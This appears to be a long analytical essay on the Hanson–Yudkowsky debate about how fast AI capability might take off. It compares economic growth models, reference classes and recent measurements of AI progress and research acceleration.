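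Yudkowsky's model does have fewer assumptions. Hanson's assumes constant interest rates, capital that never wears out and machines that are ready for work the moment someone pays for them. Most of these are ordinary simplifications that economists have long used and criticised, and on their own they yield only the familiar growth rate of 4.3%. To reach 45%, Hanson must also assume that machines replace workers one for one and that computer prices keep falling at the old rate afterwards. Yudkowsky's explosion requires chip progress to depend on research time alone. Economists had vetted Hanson's framework, but nobody had tested these last three assumptions on a real economy, so his forecast remained unvetted.

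*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a later review of growth models, found very fast growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but high confidence unwarranted. The questions it leaves open include physical bottlenecks, which are a problem for Yudkowsky's model, and the economic value of superhuman abilities, which Hanson's model omits.

### Models that explode

Hanson posted "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" on the same day as Yudkowsky's post. The title refers to sales forecasts that stay flat and then shoot upwards. Yudkowsky had just written that an AI would either stall or explode, because it was unlikely to improve at a pace that happened to suit human observers. Hanson imagined a company making the same kind of argument. It studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all are either slow or fast. Investors lose most of a million dollars if demand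 is slow and make billions if it is fast, so the plan looks attractive even if the chance of fast demand is 0.1%. But however many fast models someone can write down, very few million-dollar investments have ever made billions, and few nations or species have grown a thousandfold.

Yudkowsky replied that most AIs would indeed not take off, but that the existence of Microsoft and Google shows that no universal law of diminishing returns prevents such growth. He thought that many of the diminishing returns in human economies come from poor incentives, regulation and taxes, which would not apply inside a single mind. An AI that improves itself would also feed its output back into the process that produced it, like a bondholder who starts to reinvest the payments.

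Hanson said that "the mere ability to find models wherein an explosion happens says little" about whether one will, and that he had never claimed nothing explodes. He thought diminishing returns had a more basic cause, that people make the easiest improvements first. He also saw nothing special in the feedback. For example, better transport lets an economy specialise more, and some of that specialisation goes into improving transport.

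Microsoft's success shows that explosive growth is possible, but Hanson was arguing about how often it happens, so his argument was the stronger one in that exchange. However, he based his estimate that such growth is rare on companies, nations and species, and it applies to AI only if those are the right cases to compare it with. The same caution applies to his own learning-by-doing variant, in which growth also accelerates without limit.

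### Yudkowsky's other methods

Yudkowsky suggested other methods for forecasters on 9 December, in "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc." One is to ask which outcomes are possible before asking which will happen. Another is to look for several arguments that would each be enough alone, and to check that each still makes sense when cut to fit on a T-shirt, so that it does not depend on many details all being right.

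If three independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 49%. Yudkowsky's first slogan was the question of what happens to Moore's Law when computers do the research. The second was that humans are very similar to chimpanzees in brain design and yet far more powerful. The third was that humans have only four times a chimpanzee's brain volume, while an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much computing power. The second and third both depend on the chimpanzee comparison and would probably fail together. Yudkowsky claimed only that the three were separate "to some extent".

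He also proposed what he called antiprediction. He gave the example of a man who put his chances in a new lottery at fifty-fifty, since he would either win or not. Predicting that the man will lose is an antiprediction. It needs no special knowledge, because almost every combination of balls makes him lose. Yudkowsky applied this to the speed of AI takeoff. On processors that perform two billion steps a second, 10^15 sequential steps take about six days and 10^19 take about 158 years. He did not consider the range between them wide, so he thought an AI that takes off at all would probably do so in less than a week or more than a century, and that a slow one would lose to a faster rival.

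The range looks narrow only on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase gets the same weight. Yudkowsky mentioned a scale from the Planck time, about 10^−43 seconds, to the age of the universe. The table shows how spreading the probabilities evenly over other ranges changes them.

| How the chances are spread | Under 6 days | 6 days to 158 years | Over 158 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, Planck time to age of universe | 80% | 7% | 13% |
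| Logarithmic, one processor step to age of universe | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Logarithmic, one hour to 1,000 years | 31% | 58% | 12% |
| Ordinary time, up to 1,000 years | under 0.01% | 16% | 84% |

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on a choice of scale that he did not defend. A lottery machine makes every combination of balls equally likely, but nothing comparable makes each tenfold range of takeoff times equally likely. People also write the first programs, build the chips and run many of the experiments, which is a reason to expect human timescales, at least early on. Yudkowsky himself called this version of his own argument "pretty naive".

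Yudkowsky judged the strength of a prediction by asking himself what he thought he knew and why he thought so, how much he worried about having to explain a failure, and how indignant he would be if the prediction failed despite his analysis. The first question can expose a missing reason. The other two measure confidence, and a person can be very confident in a wrong theory. The later essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argued that very high confidence in a fast takeoff would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because its supporters had not yet dealt with many possible arguments for a slow one.

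### Hanson's later answer

Hanson returned to the subject in *Vet Abstractions*, which probably dates from 2023 or later, since a reader's comment on it mentions GPT-4, released in March 2023. He wrote that academics at least challenge and refine the abstractions they use, while educated people outside universities often adopt new ones with less testing. In the second group he included the "rationalists", the community that grew up around blogs such as Overcoming Bias, though he enjoyed their company and shared their taste for abstraction. He said that his main criticism of AI risk discussions, which he had often repeated, was that their abstractions needed more vetting. He did not name an abstraction in those discussions that had failed a test.

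The post also bears on Yudkowsky's request for a stated criterion. Hanson suggested testing abstract claims on examples, looking for patterns that fit them, and checking whether related abstractions lead to the same conclusions. He then wrote that there is "no general answer", because each field has its own tests. A reader objected that respected scholars had also run medicine before the twentieth century and got most of it wrong, and that the solution was a closer connection to experiments and proofs. Testing claims on examples, as Hanson suggested, meets this objection where such examples exist.

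## Which past events AI takeoff should be compared with

Hanson treated AI as the next event in a series with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, because after each of them growth became much faster across the whole population or economy. Yudkowsky thought that only the origin of life and the origin of human minds were comparable, two events in which something new appeared and soon outdid everything that came before. A forecast about AI therefore depends largely on which of these events it is compared with.

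Yudkowsky made this complaint about Hanson's list in *Whence Your Abstractions?* in November 2008. He argued that an abstraction draws a boundary around certain things, and people then expect the same of everything inside it. Using the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was therefore "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He compared predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people who drank it with predicting this from what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock, and Yudkowsky wanted that kind of reason for grouping farming with AI. Hanson replied that his list was not arbitrary, since Yudkowsky's own scenario was a sudden speed-up caused by stronger feedback, which growth economists already studied.

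Yudkowsky's list came from a distinction he had drawn in June 2008 between a process that designs things and the things it designs. The things designed had rarely changed the process, though sex and writing did. Cats did not improve the natural selection that produced them, and the people who invented science had much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no fixed part doing the designing, and Yudkowsky called this a break with the entire past since the first replicator.

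That explains why Yudkowsky left out farming and industry, which did not change the human brain. It also means that neither of his two events closely matches AI, and two events that happened once each are a poor guide to the speed of a third. In "What Core Argument?", on 10 December, Hanson asked why anyone should accept this reference class. The question was fair, since Yudkowsky had used his theory to pick the events that he wanted to support it. Hanson's list at least included numbers that others could check.

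### The growth modes and their data

The numbers come from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Hanson took the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of total world production and replaced the oldest ones, which gave him 54 data points from 2 million BC to 2000. He then fitted two models to the data. The first adds four exponential curves together, and the second combines three, with an extra number for how sudden each of the two transitions is. Each curve needs a starting level and a growth rate, so both models have eight adjustable numbers.

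| Growth mode | Doubling time with four curves | Doubling time with three curves |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode (forecast) | about 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The forecast uses the ratios between the growth rates of past modes, as in Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article. In the three-curve model, farming doubled about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Hunting doubled about 152 times as fast as the brains of the largest-brained animals had before it. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks for the next mode. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but the precision comes from three ratios, one of which compares the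 growth of an economy with the growth of animal brains.

The four-curve model fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. Its extra mode splits the rise of industry into two smaller jumps, so it can yield a forecast doubling time of four years. The two models have the same number of parameters and fit the same 54 points about equally well, but their forecasts can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Hanson's paper therefore has the problem Yudkowsky described in "Underconstrained Abstractions".

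Hanson also refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with the next hundred years. World production rose by a factor of 37 over that period. The four-curve model forecast a factor of 35 and the three-curve model 22, yet Hanson preferred the three-curve model. The three-curve formula also implies that world production would rise by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, but it doubled.

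### One accelerating curve

A single smooth curve can describe the same history with fewer parameters. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, began from the equation

d*y*/d*t* = *s* × *y*^(1 + *B*),

where *y* is world production and *s* and *B* are constants. This is Moravec's equation again, with 1 + *B* as the exponent *p*, so production reaches infinity at a definite date if *B* is above zero. Roodman added random shocks, fitted the model to data since 10,000 BC, and estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by about 46%. The median date for infinite production is 2047.

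No economy can produce an infinite amount, and Roodman took the result as a sign that growth may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. One reason to doubt such forecasts is that an earlier one failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Roodman's curve also overestimates recent growth. Without the shocks, a curve with *B* at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but the doubling since 2000 works out at 3.7% a year.

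Hanson had also tried a smooth curve. His best one reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, much worse than his growth modes. But it had only three adjustable numbers, while the growth modes had eight, and average error is not a full test of fit. In an online discussion, Roodman pointed out that any curve fits any data if the whole difference is attributed to error, so a proper test must also check whether the errors look random. By Hanson's own account, his errors do not look random, since he attributed most of them to fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years.

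Roodman's test gave some support to the idea that growth comes in jumps. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of an economy as large as the actual one in 1820. He was open to the possibility that growth accelerates in episodes, but he didn't think this made an explosion less likely. If the economy doubled in days during Hanson's next growth mode, the mode after that could arrive within days and double the economy in seconds.

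The discussion concerned Garfinkel's 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which questioned the data behind both approaches. Garfinkel traced the economist Michael Kremer's population estimates for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. The criticism also applies to Hanson's paper, because Hanson used data from De Long, who relied on the same population estimates as Kremer. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two data points, populations of about ten thousand and about half a million. His doubling time for hunters and one of the ratios in his forecast depend heavily on them.

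Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 might be too poor to use. An error of 1.5 times in the population estimate for AD 1 would change the conclusion. But he thought that people with poor data should fall back on the simpler theory, which he took to be continuous acceleration. Three separate exponentials need more parameters, and he said they fit the period after 1500 terribly. Hanson had found much the same, which is why he needed a fourth curve or a gradual transition.

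The two approaches differ most in how much warning they imply. On a smooth curve, growth should rise noticeably for years before an explosion. But in Hanson's illustration of a new mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks, the growth rate is less than 0.4% above normal one year and 6% above normal the next. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Neither curve can show whether one AI would get far ahead of the others, since both describe total world production.

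### When the causes change

Yudkowsky gave a general reason to distrust all such curves in his 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". He cited the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's argument that a pattern in past data may fail when a new policy changes the behaviour behind it. In the usual example, unemployment used to be low when inflation was high, but governments could not rely on this to keep unemployment down, because workers came to expect the inflation and asked for higher wages. The critique supports Yudkowsky's 2008 objection to extending Moore's Law past the point where AI does the engineering.

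The critique is a good reason for doubt, but we can't tell from it whether the new trend will be faster or slower. That requires a theory of the causes, such as the economics behind Roodman's curve. More people have more ideas, better technology raises production, and for most of history higher production fed more people. Roodman notes that the last link has weakened, with US population growth falling from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If companies can spend money to create machine researchers, they may restore the link. This is a better argument for comparing AI with farming than the shape of a growth curve, because it is based on a cause that the two may share.

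### AI progress since 2019

Debates about AI progress can now draw on direct measurements. The best known come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days, or about seven months. Progress has since been faster. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) reported growth of about ten times a year, compared with about three times before 2024, and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still ten times a year. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

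A single exponential at the old rate clearly no longer fits. As in economic history, the remaining choice is between a jump from one steady rate to another and a rate that keeps rising. Suppose that the horizon starts at 27 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. If every later doubling takes as long, the horizon is about 270 hours after one year and 2,700 after two. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon is about 390 hours after one year and 37,000 after two, and it becomes infinite after three. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4 after one year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a 95% confidence interval for a single model of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is a factor of 12. The later tasks are longer and should narrow such intervals, but another year of data might still not be enough to tell the two patterns apart.

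The faster pace is probably real. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

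Steady exponential growth in human task time also need not mean a steady rise in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This does not explain the recent speed-up, however, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

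Success on these tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study is part of research, so this weakness matters for any forecast of self-improving AI.

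A different measure has changed even more sharply. OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predict text from its own code base, before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. In that fit, the prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Two straight lines can only show a change of pace as a sudden break, so the result would look like one of Hanson's jumps even if the pace had changed gradually.

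### Whether automated research would speed itself up

None of these trends shows what is causing the faster progress. METR investigated the cause at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, though much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the commenter dprkay replotted the published results and found that they also fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before.

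In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's estimate meant a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this under a 4% chance. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The median date was February 2027 in the model runs that matched the new estimate, while simpler extrapolations gave dates as late as mid-2028.

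Replacing human researchers would not by itself produce an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power. He divides the process into three steps: better AI does more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. One can write this as a formula if capability has a scale on which ratios make sense. Let a 1% improvement in AI raise research work by *a*%, let 1% more work raise effective effort by *b*%, and let 1% more accumulated effort improve AI by *c*%. If *x* is the accumulated effort, then, in suitable units,

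d*x*/d*t* = *x*^(*a* × *b* × *c*).

This is Moravec's equation again, and the growth rate of *x* rises only if *a* × *b* × *c* is greater than 1. For example, after accumulated effort has doubled ten times, its growth rate will have quadrupled if the product is 1.2, or fallen to a quarter of its initial value if the product is 0.8.

Nobody has measured the product well enough to know whether it is above or below 1. Davidson thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed and the third a little stronger. On the second, he argues that the doubled pace at Anthropic shows computing power is not yet holding research back severely, though it could later. He concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but "Still could go either way". The doubling cannot settle the question, because AI could double the pace of research once and then run into diminishing returns. Even in that case,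 Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

Acceleration may also be temporary. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes growth that is exponential while humans do the research, then accelerates as machines shorten each round of improvement. Once the rounds cannot get much shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally levels off. In that account, a steady trend, an accelerating trend and Hanson's two growth modes could all accurately describe different parts of the same history.

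### Yudkowsky's concession

Yudkowsky has admitted that part of his 2008 picture was wrong. On 18 September 2021, he commented on notes by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn about his recent debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The comment, published in *Follow-ups to the Ngo/Yudkowsky conversation*, says that deep learning in the 2010s had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson. Deep learning trains large neural networks on data, so it was neither the copied brain that Hanson had expected nor Yudkowsky's hand-written program.

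Yudkowsky was arguing by this that events can be more extreme than the part of his theory he is sure of, so a takeoff might begin with AI less capable than the level at which he could confidently predict one. He did not mean it as a point in Hanson's favour. He also distinguished AI improving itself from AI improving just because companies use more computing power and longer training, which the 2008 debate had often conflated. He said the second kind of improvement might be large, but his theory did not strongly constrain how fast it would go. He firmly predicted that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would be able to improve itself explosively.

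Hanson's later writing on AI risk, including *Vet Abstractions*, repeats his complaint about untested ideas. The complaint has some force against Yudkowsky's revised position, because years of smooth progress below von Neumann's level would not contradict the firm prediction. The time horizons and growth rates measurable now therefore do little to test it. These measurements do count against the 2008 expectation that a powerful AI would appear suddenly from almost nothing, since AI models have been useful, widely sold and steadily improving for years.
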